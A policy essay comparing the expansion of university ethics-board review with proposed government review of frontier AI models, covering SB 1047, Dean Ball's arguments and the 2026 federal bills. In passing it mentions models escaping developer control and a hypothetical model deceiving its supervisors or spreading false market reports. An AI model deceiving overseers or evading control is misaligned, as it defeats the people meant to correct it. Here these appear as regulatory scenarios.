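The evidence of waste was strongest for multi-site studies, and the government did the most to limit review there. Since 2018, the NIH has required a single IRB to review each multi-site study it funds, instead of one at every hospital. The revised Common Rule has a similar requirement for other federally funded research.

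INVESTED, a trial of flu vaccines for people with heart disease, was an early test of central review. Sites that handed review to a central board got approval in an average of 81 days, compared with 121 days at other sites, according to the Institute for Progress. The sites using the central board also reported higher initial costs and more administrative work because the process was new to them, and some still did parts of the review themselves.

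Later evidence suggests that the trouble persisted. Pearce cites several studies from after 2018. In one, from 2023, Green and colleagues found duplicate local reviews and slow starts five years into the policy. Another, he reports, concluded that single-board review had often "shifted or even increased burden rather than reduced it". Pearce is replying to Min-Fu Tsan, who argues that the mandate has eliminated the delays that multiple boards used to cause. Pearce chose his studies to support his side of the argument, but the Institute for Progress, which favors central review, reports much the same problem.

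The duplication often arises from "local context", the information a central board needs from each site, such as the state's law on consent. The Institute says that universities have stretched this into a second ethical review, which it calls "local context creep". The universities no longer had the right to decide, but they still had the staff and forms for review, and they still feared inspectors.

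The Institute's own proposal would let federally funded researchers choose any qualified board and forbid their university to review the study again. Slow boards would lose customers. The obvious objection is that boards would compete by being lenient. The Institute replies that all boards face the same federal rules and audits, and that its plan would require accreditation and add spot checks. But researchers can easily see a board's speed and price, while nobody can measure how well it protects people. Competition would almost certainly make review faster, but no one could be sure whether it also made review worse.

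### The dispute over group harms

While some reformers try to shrink review, others want it to cover more. In the February 2025 issue of the *American Journal of Bioethics*, Chapman and colleagues proposed large changes to IRBs so that they would address group harms, which affect a whole community, including people who never took part in the study.

Suppose researchers collect DNA from 200 people in a community of 2,000 and report that its members have a high genetic risk of a mental illness. Employers then start avoiding all 2,000. The review board may have made sure that the 200 gave proper consent and that nobody could identify them, but it had no duty to the other 1,800, and the long-range-effects rule arguably required it to ignore them.

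Consent can't solve this problem. Waeiss and colleagues point out in their reply that a person who refuses to take part is still exposed if others in the group agree. Researchers may also define the group wrongly, for instance by using a broad ethnic label for a much narrower population.

Waeiss and colleagues share Chapman's concern but don't want IRBs to handle it. They say that the boards already have too much work and too little support, that members often don't know the existing rules well, and that boards are ill-equipped to predict what will happen after a study ends. They add that there is still no strong evidence that complying with IRBs protects participants. That lack of evidence is a reason not to give the boards a new and harder job.

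They prefer something like Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which is separate from the IRB. Before a researcher receives a grant, faculty colleagues help her foresee harms to groups or society and write down what she will do about them. The review covers risks outside the IRB's scope, such as a biased AI model that makes access to health care less equal. The European Research Council does something similar for projects with complex ethical issues, and writes the researcher's promises into the grant contract.

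Several people who wrote the editorial helped develop the Stanford programme, so they aren't neutral about it. But they acknowledge its main weakness. Reviewing hundreds or thousands of proposals would take a great deal of colleagues' time and slow grants, and they worry that a larger version would turn into an "ethics checklist".

Review boards that began weighing group harms despite the rule would be engaging in mission creep. Federal agencies could avoid this by openly changing the rule to include such harms, though that might still be a mistake. A separate body would also avoid mission creep by the boards, and it would keep arguments about society out of decisions about whether a drug trial is safe. That body would still need limits, because a researcher who can't get her grant until her colleagues are satisfied in effect faces a second review board.

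## The argument that AI review will expand, and the objections to it

Much of the growth of human-subjects review happened without a vote in Congress, and some critics expect AI review to grow in the same way. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People blame a reviewer for the harms it lets through, but rarely for the benefits it blocks.
2. A review body that finds few catastrophes looks for other work.
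3. Groups that feel threatened by AI take their concerns to whoever has power over models.
4. Vague terms and adjustable thresholds let the review body act on those concerns.
5. Nobody pushes back with equal force.

The review therefore ends up covering much more than the harms that justified it.

Fear of blame, idleness or outside pressure could each be enough to make a reviewer want to expand its review. But the argument also requires both that the law leave room for expansion and that opponents be too weak to stop it.

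### Dean Ball's regulator with too little to do

Dean Ball, the critic of impact assessments, made this argument in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, published in Hyperdimensional in 2024 while California was considering SB 1047. He assumes that AI will probably threaten the interests of well-connected groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers over the next ten to twenty years, and that regulators respond to political pressure from such groups or from politicians who depend on them.

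Ball imagines working at the Frontier Model Division, the agency the bill would have created to guard against catastrophes. If terrorists were using AI to shut down water plants, the FBI would step in and the state attorney general would sue the developer, so the Division would have less to do than one might think. If there were no such attacks, it would have almost nothing to do. It couldn't approve or reject models, and its official job would be to receive and file companies' safety certificates. But its staff would want to show that the agency was worth its budget.

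Suppose parents then start teaching their children at home with AI, or send them to private schools that use AI to cut costs. Public schools lose pupils, and some teachers lose their jobs. The teachers' unions are among the most powerful groups in Californian politics. The software that replaces a teacher probably runs on the same general models that the Division oversees, so unions and legislators ask the Division whether the models are biased, whether they follow the state curriculum, and what happens if a child asks one how to make a bomb. The Division has no authority to investigate any of this, but it has expertise in the models, and it can't risk annoying the people who set its budget.

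An official then rereads the developers' filings. Under the bill, developers had to provide reasonable assurance, with a margin for safety, that their models weren't dangerous. Experts disagree about what that takes, so she can nearly always find something to question. She writes a stern letter, then demands internal records, and perhaps the state sues. In the next session, grateful legislators give the Division more staff and wider powers.

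The version of the bill that Ball read covered a newly trained model only if training cost at least $100 million, but it set no minimum cost for fine-tuned versions of a covered model. Those were covered if the fine-tuning used enough compute, and the Division could change that threshold at will. Ball saw nothing to stop the Division from lowering it until nearly every model used in American schools or law firms came under its authority.

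The story is plausible, but only part of it is mission creep. Nobody authorised the Division to protect teachers' jobs, so using a catastrophe certificate to pressure a company over schools would be creep or abuse. When the legislature later gives the Division power over school software, it assigns the Division a new mission, and voters can see who did it. A court would probably throw out a suit that had nothing to do with catastrophes, though the company might settle first to avoid the legal costs.

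### What became of SB 1047, and of Ball's argument

Ball's claim about the Division can't be tested, because legislators replaced it with a Board of Frontier Models in August 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill the next month. SB 53, the weaker law that followed, leaves its thresholds to the legislature.

Ball has since moved from criticising regulators to proposing alternatives. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models, partly because any definition of a dangerous model goes out of date and is hard to update. In April 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, Ball wrote in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that no single licensing body could handle the full range of AI's risks, and that both the industry and its opponents would put pressure on such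 a body. But he thought that leaving AI alone was unlikely to work any more.

By late June he was arguing that Executive Order 14409 had created a "de facto involuntary licensing" system, according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*. He complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model cleared. He was about to join OpenAI, where he is now head of Strategic Futures, according to the newsletter issue *6/25*, so he has an interest in the matter, though he had been making the basic argument for two years.

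Ball had predicted that an idle agency would slowly gather power. In 2026, officials instead reacted to a model that could break into computers, and within a few months they were deciding who could use it.

### Blame for harm and blame for delay

Suppose that delaying Heron's release by two weeks costs each of ten million users $2. They lose $20 million in total, but few would complain to a senator about losing $2. If a gang instead used Heron to do $20 million of damage to one hospital, the official who had cleared the model might lose her job. An official who cares about her career will therefore delay models too often.

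University administrators behaved much like this after the federal suspensions of 1998 to 2001. Drug regulators are a less convincing example. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), studies what he calls approval regulation, in which a company must test a product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. In a preliminary essay, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) points out that the FDA has relaxed some of its demands and increasingly approves drugs on "surrogate endpoints", such as whether a tumour shrinks, before it knows whether patients live longer. In some fields, most or all new drugs now reach the market this way. Researchers still dispute whether those drugs help patients as much as promised, but a regulator that feared only the blame for bad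 drugs would probably not have taken that risk.

The likely difference is that people with cancer know what they are waiting for. Whether AI users know this depends on when the delay happens. Fable's customers lost the model after using it for three days, and critics immediately blamed the government. A delay in a confidential review before launch would draw far fewer complaints, because hardly anyone would know about it.

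Caution can also grow without anyone measuring it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, write that the main cost of approval regulation is the testing that companies do beforehand to satisfy the regulator. A regulator could therefore approve every model on time and still cause developers to spend months on unnecessary tests.

### Whether reviewers look for more work

Ball's idle official is imaginary, but in a 2019 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Jim Ross described a real board that kept growing. He spent 16 years as chair or co-chair of the IRB at a consulting firm that mostly did health surveys and evaluations. In 1994 a federal institute told the firm that it had to review one small project before the institute would award the money. The firm formed a board of six employees and an outside ethicist, and the members expected to disband after the review.

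The firm's leaders kept the board in case other clients asked for reviews. Board members soon began arguing that the board should review more of the firm's projects. Because the board could delay a project and its revenue, departments without a member on the board asked for seats. The board decided that only it could declare a project exempt, and the firm eventually promised the government to review all its research on people, whoever paid for it.

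Staff also brought the board ethical problems outside its remit, such as a client misrepresenting a study's results. Some members wanted the board to take these on, but it usually sent staff to the firm's leaders instead. Ross adds that boards also come under pressure to approve projects, especially when business is bad.

His board stretched its remit at least once. Lawyers for a manufacturer had designed a court-ordered study to understate the harm from polluted water. The study was unlikely to hurt participants, but its results could have deprived residents of compensation. The board worked to strengthen the design, and the client cancelled the contract. The rule against weighing long-range effects arguably covers a court's use of a study's findings. The board's intervention is hard to regret, but remits grow through sympathetic cases like this one.

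This is one chairman's memory of one board, and it only partly supports Ball. The members wanted more work because they had come to believe in what they were doing, not because they were bored. Other people had also noticed their power.

AI reviewers already have plenty of work. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million a year rather than $10 million, but still considers it too little to assess models systematically. Staff who have more models than they can assess have little reason to look for extra work, such as checking homework software for bias.

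Ball's prediction for a world with real attacks has held up better. He expected more powerful agencies to take over, and in 2026 the NSA and the Commerce Department did. CAISI's remit had also grown by then, but officials above it had assigned the new tasks, many of them through the AI Action Plan, which Ball helped to draft.

### Who brings their concerns to the reviewer

In 2026 the groups asking for wider review were mostly safety advocates, who worried about biological weapons and models that escape control. There is no public sign yet that a teachers' union has asked a model reviewer to protect its members' jobs.

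Political complaints have reached an agency that doesn't review models before release. Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* notes that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices business conduct in general, intends to pursue AI companies if it considers ideological bias in their models to be a deceptive practice. Ball is probably right that people with a grievance about AI look for an official with power over AI companies, but they have several to choose from. A teachers' union would get more from a state law on AI in schools, which could also cover models too weak to concern a frontier reviewer.

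A reviewer becomes worth lobbying when it alone can do something, such as stop a release. The departments at Ross's firm asked for seats on the board once they saw it could hold up projects. If CAISI can only send Alder a report, a union gains little by influencing the report, but if the same staff could keep Heron off the market, every group with a grievance would have a reason to call them before launch.

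### How much room the law leaves

The FDA's review of drugs expanded from safety to effectiveness before the law required it. The law of 1906 let officials act against a bad drug only once it was on sale. In 1938 Congress required approval before sale, based on evidence of safety. Congress didn't require proof that a drug worked until 1962, but Carpenter writes that much of the modern system for reviewing effectiveness was in place before then. Years of reviewing safety had given officials the methods and evidence to judge effectiveness.

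This is close to what Ball fears, but few patients would want to undo it. It also served the original purpose fairly well, because a drug's side effects are worth risking only if the drug works.

AI reviewers would find it harder than drug reviewers to know where to stop. Drug reviewers have about a century of evidence on how drugs go wrong, so they know to look for liver damage and can count the cases. Carpenter and Ezell argue that nobody can list AI's possible harms this way, and that regulators would have to consider harms that have never happened. They warn that an imagined catastrophe shouldn't by itself justify the strictest response. Even so, a reviewer whose job includes thinking up new dangers has an honest reason to widen the review each time she thinks of one.

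A reviewer of AI models also has no obvious unit to review. A drug is a particular molecule, but people can adapt a model in thousands of ways. Carpenter notes that if too many versions count as products, reviewers must divide their attention among them and become more likely to miss a dangerous one. Expanding the review could therefore make it less effective at its original purpose.

China's review of AI has already expanded, according to *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026). The government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for public generative AI services in 2023. Regulators later withheld approval until a model satisfied them on safety and on "core socialist values", which turned registration into licensing. Loesel fears that an American president could likewise begin by asking for safeguards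 against hacking and later demand to know why a model's answers contradict federal policy.

The growth in Chinese regulators' power over release is a warning, because a registry can become a veto with very little change. The political test is weaker evidence of mission creep, because China's 2023 rules openly required AI services to uphold core socialist values, so regulators were enforcing a purpose the government had stated from the start. American developers can also sue, although a court may rule too late to help them.

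In the United States, the room for expansion varies widely. SB 53 has a closed list of harms that only legislators can change. The federal review depends on a classified threshold, and outsiders wouldn't know if officials changed it.

### Who pushes back

The claim that nobody pushes back is the weakest part of the argument. Opponents of SB 1047 won a veto. New York's governor had the RAISE Act rewritten, and technology leaders reportedly helped to stop President Trump's first order on model testing, which he replaced with a weaker one. Historians and sociologists never had that kind of influence over IRBs.

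But companies may resist less once a reviewer can block their products. Carpenter and Ezell explain that even a profitable drug company has strong reasons to behave well with the FDA, because it will need approval for its next drug too, and a good reputation can make approval both faster and more likely. Alder would have the same reasons, since it would need approval for a new model every few months. It might fight hard against a bill, then quietly do whatever the resulting agency asked.

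Large companies may also welcome some expansions. If a new test costs $5 million, Alder can pay for it more easily than a start-up can, and may be happy to see it become compulsory. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026), Kristian Stout warns that voluntary review could become a barrier that favours established companies. Economists call a regulator captured when it serves the industry it is supposed to control. A captured reviewer might therefore ask for more tests rather than fewer. Carpenter raises capture as a question for AI but doesn't answer it.

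The public mostly wants more regulation. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and that only 2% think AI is advancing too slowly. The group, which campaigns for such rules, expects that a presidential veto could still stop a strong bill in the Congress elected in November 2026. But if such a bill passed, Congress would have expanded regulation openly rather than through mission creep.

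People also disagree about whether an expansion can be reversed. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that government interventions in AI often get partly reversed, "but something usually sticks". Fable fits this description, because the government lifted its restrictions on the model, as AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports, but still has Anthropic's promise of more early access to future models.

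Carpenter finds no historical evidence that regulation moves in only one direction. He expects AI rules to be easier to reverse than drug rules for quite a while, because laboratories, professions and companies haven't yet organised around AI rules. This seems right for now, and it suggests that hiring is worth watching, because once universities employed specialists to run human-subjects review, even exemptions went through those specialists' offices.

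### Whether a scandal would produce a broader law

One reader replied to Ball's 2024 essay that refusing a narrow agency could lead to a much worse one. In the reader's example, people trick a model into producing something racist and shocking, and an interest group exploits the incident. If the Frontier Model Division existed, it would make a small concession to show that it was responding. Without the division, politicians would write a new law during the panic. The reader expected that law to be broader, and its regulator to have all the incentives Ball had described.

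The history of drug law partly supports the reader. The weak law of 1906 didn't prevent the drug crises of the 1930s, and Congress responded by letting officials veto unsafe drugs. But a narrow regulator doesn't reliably prevent a broader law. The FDA already had that veto when the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad, and Congress still responded in 1962 by also requiring that drugs be effective. Similarly, a review policy for federal research grants already existed when the Tuskegee study became public, and officials still rushed out wider rules.

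The United States entered 2026 without a federal law on frontier models. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argues that the White House's improvised control over Mythos is what happens without regulation. That is plausible, though SB 1047 wouldn't have prevented it, since a Californian agency couldn't have stopped the White House from pressuring Anthropic. The better lesson is that blocking a narrow law doesn't prevent government intervention. Opponents of such a law now have to compare it with what officials would do in an emergency, rather than with no regulation.

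### How AI review differs from IRBs

Thousands of local IRBs decide what American researchers may do. Each university had to guess what federal inspectors wanted, so caution became normal without anyone ordering it. Only a few reviewers assess AI models, so Congress knows whom to question and can change the rules for everyone with one law. This makes gradual, unnoticed expansion less likely, provided the rules are public. But one bad decision affects every developer at once, and there are no other boards to compare a reviewer with if it becomes unusually strict.

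IRB applicants often have little power to resist a board's demands. A graduate student who wants to interview miners can't afford a lawyer, and will probably delete a question the board objects to. The largest AI companies can call the White House, so review is less likely to expand in ways that hurt them. Their influence does much less to protect academics and small developers, who may be bound by rules that the large companies negotiated.

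The penalties differ too. The government threatened universities with the loss of research money, and the administrators who feared this didn't suffer from the delays they imposed on researchers. An AI company does suffer from its own delays, so its staff are less likely to volunteer for unnecessary review. But access to the market is worth far more than a research grant, so officials have more leverage. Willison (2026) quotes Ball's point that developers have only a few months after release to earn back their costs before competitors catch up.

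Suppose a developer, Alder, expects its new model, Heron, to earn $1 billion in its first 20 weeks, after which rivals will have something as good. Each week of delay then costs Alder about $50 million. Now suppose an official reviewing Heron for hacking risks asks for an unrelated study that costs $5 million. Alder saves money by agreeing if arguing would delay the release by more than about 17 hours. A reviewer's power to block release therefore makes the review more likely to expand.

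IRBs and AI review differ most in whom they protect. An IRB protects the people who enrol in a study, while AI review protects third parties, who could be anyone, from what other people may do with the model. AI review therefore has no list of participants to show where the reviewer's responsibility ends. This makes expansion more likely, but it also makes more of it justified, because an attack on a power grid, for example, would hurt people who never agreed to take the risk.

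AI review therefore seems more likely than IRB review to expand because officials learn how much companies will concede to get a model released, and less likely to expand because administrators are cautious.

### The 2026 case against preapproval

In May 2026, Castro wrote *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. He argued that technical decisions become political once a company needs permission to release a model. He pointed to the government's dispute with Anthropic over military work and asked how it would have gone if officials could easily have held up all of the company's commercial releases.

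Castro also considers the comparison with drugs misleading. He thinks AI models are closer to software or publishing, and American law generally punishes harmful speech afterwards instead of requiring permission beforehand. Even the narrow rule that former national security officials must submit their books for review has caused years of disputes. He expects delays, since safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. Foreign developers would keep releasing open models, so determined criminals would still get similar capabilities. He would rather improve the security of computer systems and give CAISI more money to test models by agreement.

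The aircraft figure is weak evidence about a 30-day review, although a short review can grow longer. The point about foreign models is serious, but its strength depends on how far those models lag behind American ones. If they are six months behind, holding back an American model gives a hospital up to six months to repair its software. The comparison with publishing fits most of what a model writes, but it fits much less well when a model breaks into a computer by itself.

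Officials didn't need a preapproval law to force Fable offline about a month after Castro's article, which is the best answer to the worry about politics. Sexton argues that voluntary vetting lets the White House decide case by case, and he wants Congress to make vetting mandatory. A statute could limit which dangers officials may consider and how long they may take, and Anthropic had no such limits to point to.

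Castro could reply that a new law wouldn't repeal the old ones. If Congress created a licence for frontier models and left the export rules as they were, an official who wanted to punish Alder would have two ways to do it. Mandatory vetting answers Castro's objection only if the same law restricts the government's other powers to keep a model off the market.

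## Rules meant to keep review tied to its original harms

Members of Congress drafted several bills on frontier models in 2026 but passed none. Most would give the government some power to stop a model, and some would also restrict how officials could use that power. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 expires, and its supporters have to start again. The restrictions therefore matter mainly as templates for later laws.

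### The federal proposals of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. The draft would have required large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have given CAISI a basis in law and $100 million a year, many times its present budget, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

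In July the two sponsors introduced one part of the draft separately, as the FRONTIER Act (Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The rest of the draft seems not to have advanced.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that, over three years, have spent at least $10 billion on AI and had more than $5 billion in revenue. These developers must hire a private verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to keep checking whether they control catastrophic risks well enough. Models don't need approval before release, but the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, internal use or release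 if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Trahan was rewriting the bill in November, and Lau and colleagues report that her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one.

The Senate has produced less. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and would let the government block certain unsafe models. They had published no text by mid-September, and the Senate recessed for the election without advancing a comprehensive AI package. Democrats then won the Senate, and Maria Cantwell may now chair the committee that handles AI. She wants independent auditors to verify, before a model is released, that it meets federal safeguards, according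 to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

The American AI Security Act comes closest to licensing. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November, and the House referred it to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Intelligence Committee. As MeriTalk describes the bill, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. A developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

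Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes Anthropic's draft as still early and private in November. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers and their models periodically and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic stands to benefit from its draft, which would probably have stopped the government from taking Fable offline in June.

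In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to push for a law on frontier models, but considers its scope and timing uncertain while a Republican is president. Together, the proposals contain most of the rules that could keep a review within its purpose, though no single proposal has them all.

| Rule | Where it stood in December 2026 |
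|---|---|
| Closed list of harms with numbers | In the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft. The American AI Security Act lists harms, but reports on it give no numbers |
| Fixed procedure for adding a harm | In none of these proposals. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has proposed one |
| Deadline with default release | In the American AI Security Act |
| Court order before any block | In Anthropic's draft |
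| One agency with exclusive power | In the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft |
| Published criteria and reasons | Partly in the FRONTIER Act |
| Appeal | In the FRONTIER Act, and reported for the Senate draft |
| Expiry unless renewed | In the FRONTIER Act, for orders but not for the law itself |
| Regular counts of what reviews found | In none of these proposals. An inference from the history of IRBs |

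### A closed list of harms

The FRONTIER Act copies most of its list from California's SB 53, including the thresholds of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It adds help with a "cyber weapon", which would probably cover a gang's use of Heron to plan each step of a very destructive attack. Anthropic's list has only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control.

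A list like this is the most direct defence against the expansion of review Dean Ball feared. If a teachers' union asked Commerce to suspend Heron because schools were replacing staff with it, the Secretary would have to explain how lost jobs could kill 50 people. He couldn't explain that, and a court would probably rule against him.

Officials could still stretch the list, because the bill sets no minimum probability. An official determined to act against Heron could describe an unlikely chain of events that ends in a nerve-gas attack. The word "imminent" makes this harder, though the bill defines it only as "present or impending".

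The list also doesn't limit how much the government can require for each harm. Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary at Commerce must review the minimum requirements for developers' safety plans every year and can update them as she sees fit. She could demand ten times as much paperwork from developers about the same few harms, much as universities did from researchers.

To deal with growth in the number of covered models, the bill has an unusual rule that lets the under secretary raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but never lower them. This rules out Ball's scenario of an agency that lowers a threshold until it oversees nearly every model used in schools. But the bill also tells the under secretary to set thresholds that include the models that present catastrophic risk, and the rule can prevent her from doing so. If developers learn to build an equally dangerous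 model with 3 × 10^25 operations, only Congress can bring that model under the law.

### What a closed list misses

The FRONTIER Act doesn't count a fall in the value of shares as property damage. Suppose Heron, running without supervision, spreads false reports about a bank and its shares lose $20 billion in value. If nobody is hurt and nothing else is lost, the bill wouldn't treat this as a catastrophe. The drafters probably wanted to stop companies from counting ordinary market losses as catastrophes, which is sensible, but the same wording also excludes losses from a deliberate attack on the market.

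Anthropic's list leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons. The American AI Security Act, as reported, leaves out models that escape their developer's control. An NSA tester who noticed Heron deceiving its supervisors would therefore have no listed reason to act unless the model was also hacking.

Numerical thresholds can also exclude dangers. Business Today notes in its account of Anthropic's draft that no incident disclosed by mid-October 2026 killed people on a large scale or did billions of dollars in damage. A judge who looked at the July attack on Hugging Face might therefore have found no foreseeable risk of a $1 billion loss and let the models keep running. That threshold may be right for a power as drastic as suspension, but it would be a poor one for deciding what testers may examine, because it is best to learn about a danger before it can do $1 billion of damage.

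### Adding a harm to the list

The FRONTIER Act leaves it to Congress to add harms to the review's scope. This makes every addition public and gives opponents a chance to object, but Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier models and can't be relied on to amend one quickly.

ARI would let regulators add a risk domain themselves. Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and explain their final decision, which often takes many months. This procedure prevents secret additions, but officials may bypass it by saying that the existing list already covers the new harm, or by sending out a letter of advice, as the federal office overseeing IRBs did in 1995.

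A faster method would be to let the agency add a harm temporarily. It would publish its evidence and add the harm at once, but the addition would lapse after, say, 180 days unless Congress passed a law confirming it. None of the 2026 proposals works this way. American drug law has a similar provision in the Controlled Substances Act. If a new drug is an imminent hazard, the Attorney General can ban it for two years, and then for one more, without the usual procedure. In 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration used this power against a whole class of drugs resembling fentanyl. Congress extended the ban repeatedly before making it permanent in 2025.

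That history suggests that a temporary measure can last for years because nobody wants to be responsible for ending it. But members of Congress had to vote publicly for each extension, which the administrators who expanded human-subjects review never had to do. Conversely, Congress could be distracted by a budget fight and let a real threat drop off the list. An agency could also add a harm back the day after it lapsed, unless the law required new evidence.

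Congress could also separate what reviewers may report from what they may act on. If an NSA tester sees Heron manipulating a stock market, she can record it and tell Alder, but nobody can hold back the model for it until someone adds market manipulation to the list. This rule takes few resources and works from the first day. But because Alder sells to the government, it might feel obliged to fix whatever the NSA reports, even when no law requires it.

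Combining free reporting with temporary additions seems better than using either alone. Testers could record a new danger as soon as they noticed it, and officials would need an emergency addition only if they wanted to stop a release.

### Deadlines and default release

Under the American AI Security Act, reviewers who miss the deadline lose their power over that release. This prevents the slow growth in procedure that made some harmless studies wait many months for IRB review. The deadline should also discourage reviewers from taking up unrelated topics, because a team with 30 days to test Heron for hacking and weapons risks has little time to examine its political leanings.

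Whether 30 days is short depends on how quickly competitors catch up. Suppose Alder finishes Heron, the best model in the world at that point, on 1 June, and a rival releases an equally good model seven weeks later, on 20 July. Leading models have recently kept their lead for about that long. A 30-day review delays Heron's release until 1 July, so it leads for 19 days. A 60-day review delays it until 31 July, 11 days after the rival's release, so Heron never leads.

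This assumes that nobody reviews the rival, which is likely if it comes from China. If the NSA reviews both models for the same length of time, both come out late and Heron keeps its seven-week lead. But if the NSA spends 60 days on Heron and 30 on the rival, the lead shrinks to 19 days. An official could therefore shorten Alder's lead by 30 days by asking for the extension, without finding anything wrong with Heron. The law should require a written reason for each extension, though reports of the bill don't mention such a requirement.

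A 30-day review may delay deployment by less than 30 days. If Alder needs three weeks for its own final tests, and the NSA can start at the same time, the review adds only nine days.

Default release works badly if the reviewer is understaffed. Suppose developers submit ten models a month, including modified versions of old ones, and the NSA can properly examine four. The other six are released unexamined. Doubling the review period to 60 days would delay those releases without getting the models examined, because ten more arrive the next month.

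The opposite default would be worse for developers. If no model could be released without a finished review, the queue would grow by six models a month. After a year, the NSA would have 72 models waiting and need 18 months to examine them. Understaffing would therefore turn the review into a ban, whereas under default release models would go out unreviewed. Which failure is worse depends on how dangerous the models are, but under default release, a government that disliked the review could end it just by not hiring anyone.

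The NSA could reduce the damage by examining the most worrying models first. More money would also help, but the $100 million a year in the Great American AI Act was for CAISI, and the American AI Security Act gives the work to the NSA.

Reviewers can get around a deadline. They can declare Alder's submission incomplete, so that the 30 days never start, or send a long list of precautionary recommendations on day 29. Release generally depends on carrying out the recommendations, so one that takes three months to implement delays Heron by three months, even though the review finished on time. A deadline needs to come with a rule that each recommendation must address a listed harm. Otherwise the deadline could make reviewers ask for more, since they would have no time to find out which fixes are necessary.

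Frequent releases cause a related problem. If Alder substantially improves Heron every month and each new version needs a 30-day review, some version of Heron will always be under review.

### A judge's permission and one agency in charge

Under Anthropic's draft, the government can't suspend a model until a judge agrees. An official would have to prove to the judge, who doesn't work for the president, that the danger is one of the listed harms and is large enough. This is the strongest protection in any of the proposals against growth in the reviewer's power, and against officials who want to punish a company.

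Going to a judge first takes time. A judge can act within hours in an emergency, but someone has to prepare the case, and a model that is already attacking hospitals can do a lot of harm in an afternoon. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act first and defend the decision later. It's hard to say which approach is better without knowing how often such emergencies will happen. In 2026, developers usually stopped escaped models themselves, which suggests that the government will more often need to prevent a planned release than to halt an attack. A judge would have time to consider a planned release.

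Officials can avoid going before a judge by asking a company to act voluntarily. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, apparently without any legal order, so a rule about court orders wouldn't have applied. Judges may also defer to an agency that presents classified evidence, particularly if the company's lawyers aren't allowed to see it.

Both Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act try to keep officials from using other laws instead. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way any official, "including the President", could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction imposed for that reason would be unenforceable, and a company could sue over it. These limits address the worry that a new licence would just add to the government's existing powers.

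The clause has a large gap because it applies only if officials act wholly or substantially because of an *imminent catastrophic* risk. When Commerce restricted Fable, it cited military-intelligence uses abroad and technology essential to national security. An official who wanted to do the same under the FRONTIER Act could call the danger from Heron serious but not imminent, and use the export rules as before. The official would then face fewer restrictions than when responding to a larger danger.

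Anthropic's draft, as CNA describes it, is broader because it bars every other department, agency or officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. That would probably have prevented the Fable letter. It might also prevent some ordinary law enforcement, depending on how the text defines suspension. For example, if Alder had stolen the software that Heron runs on, a prosecutor should be able to ask a court to stop Alder from using it.

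### Reasons, appeals and expiry dates

Anthropic complained in June that officials had given it only verbal evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would have to describe what makes the model dangerous, explain the basis for the order, and state what has to change before the Secretary will lift it. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, he would have to apply them before making his final finding.

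These requirements stop officials from enforcing a standard they have never written down, such as Fable's "alignment" with American interests. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any methods, and a Secretary who publishes none doesn't have to write a technical assessment. This creates a slight incentive to keep the methods secret. A better version would forbid the Secretary from issuing a final order until the methods, except for the test questions, were public.

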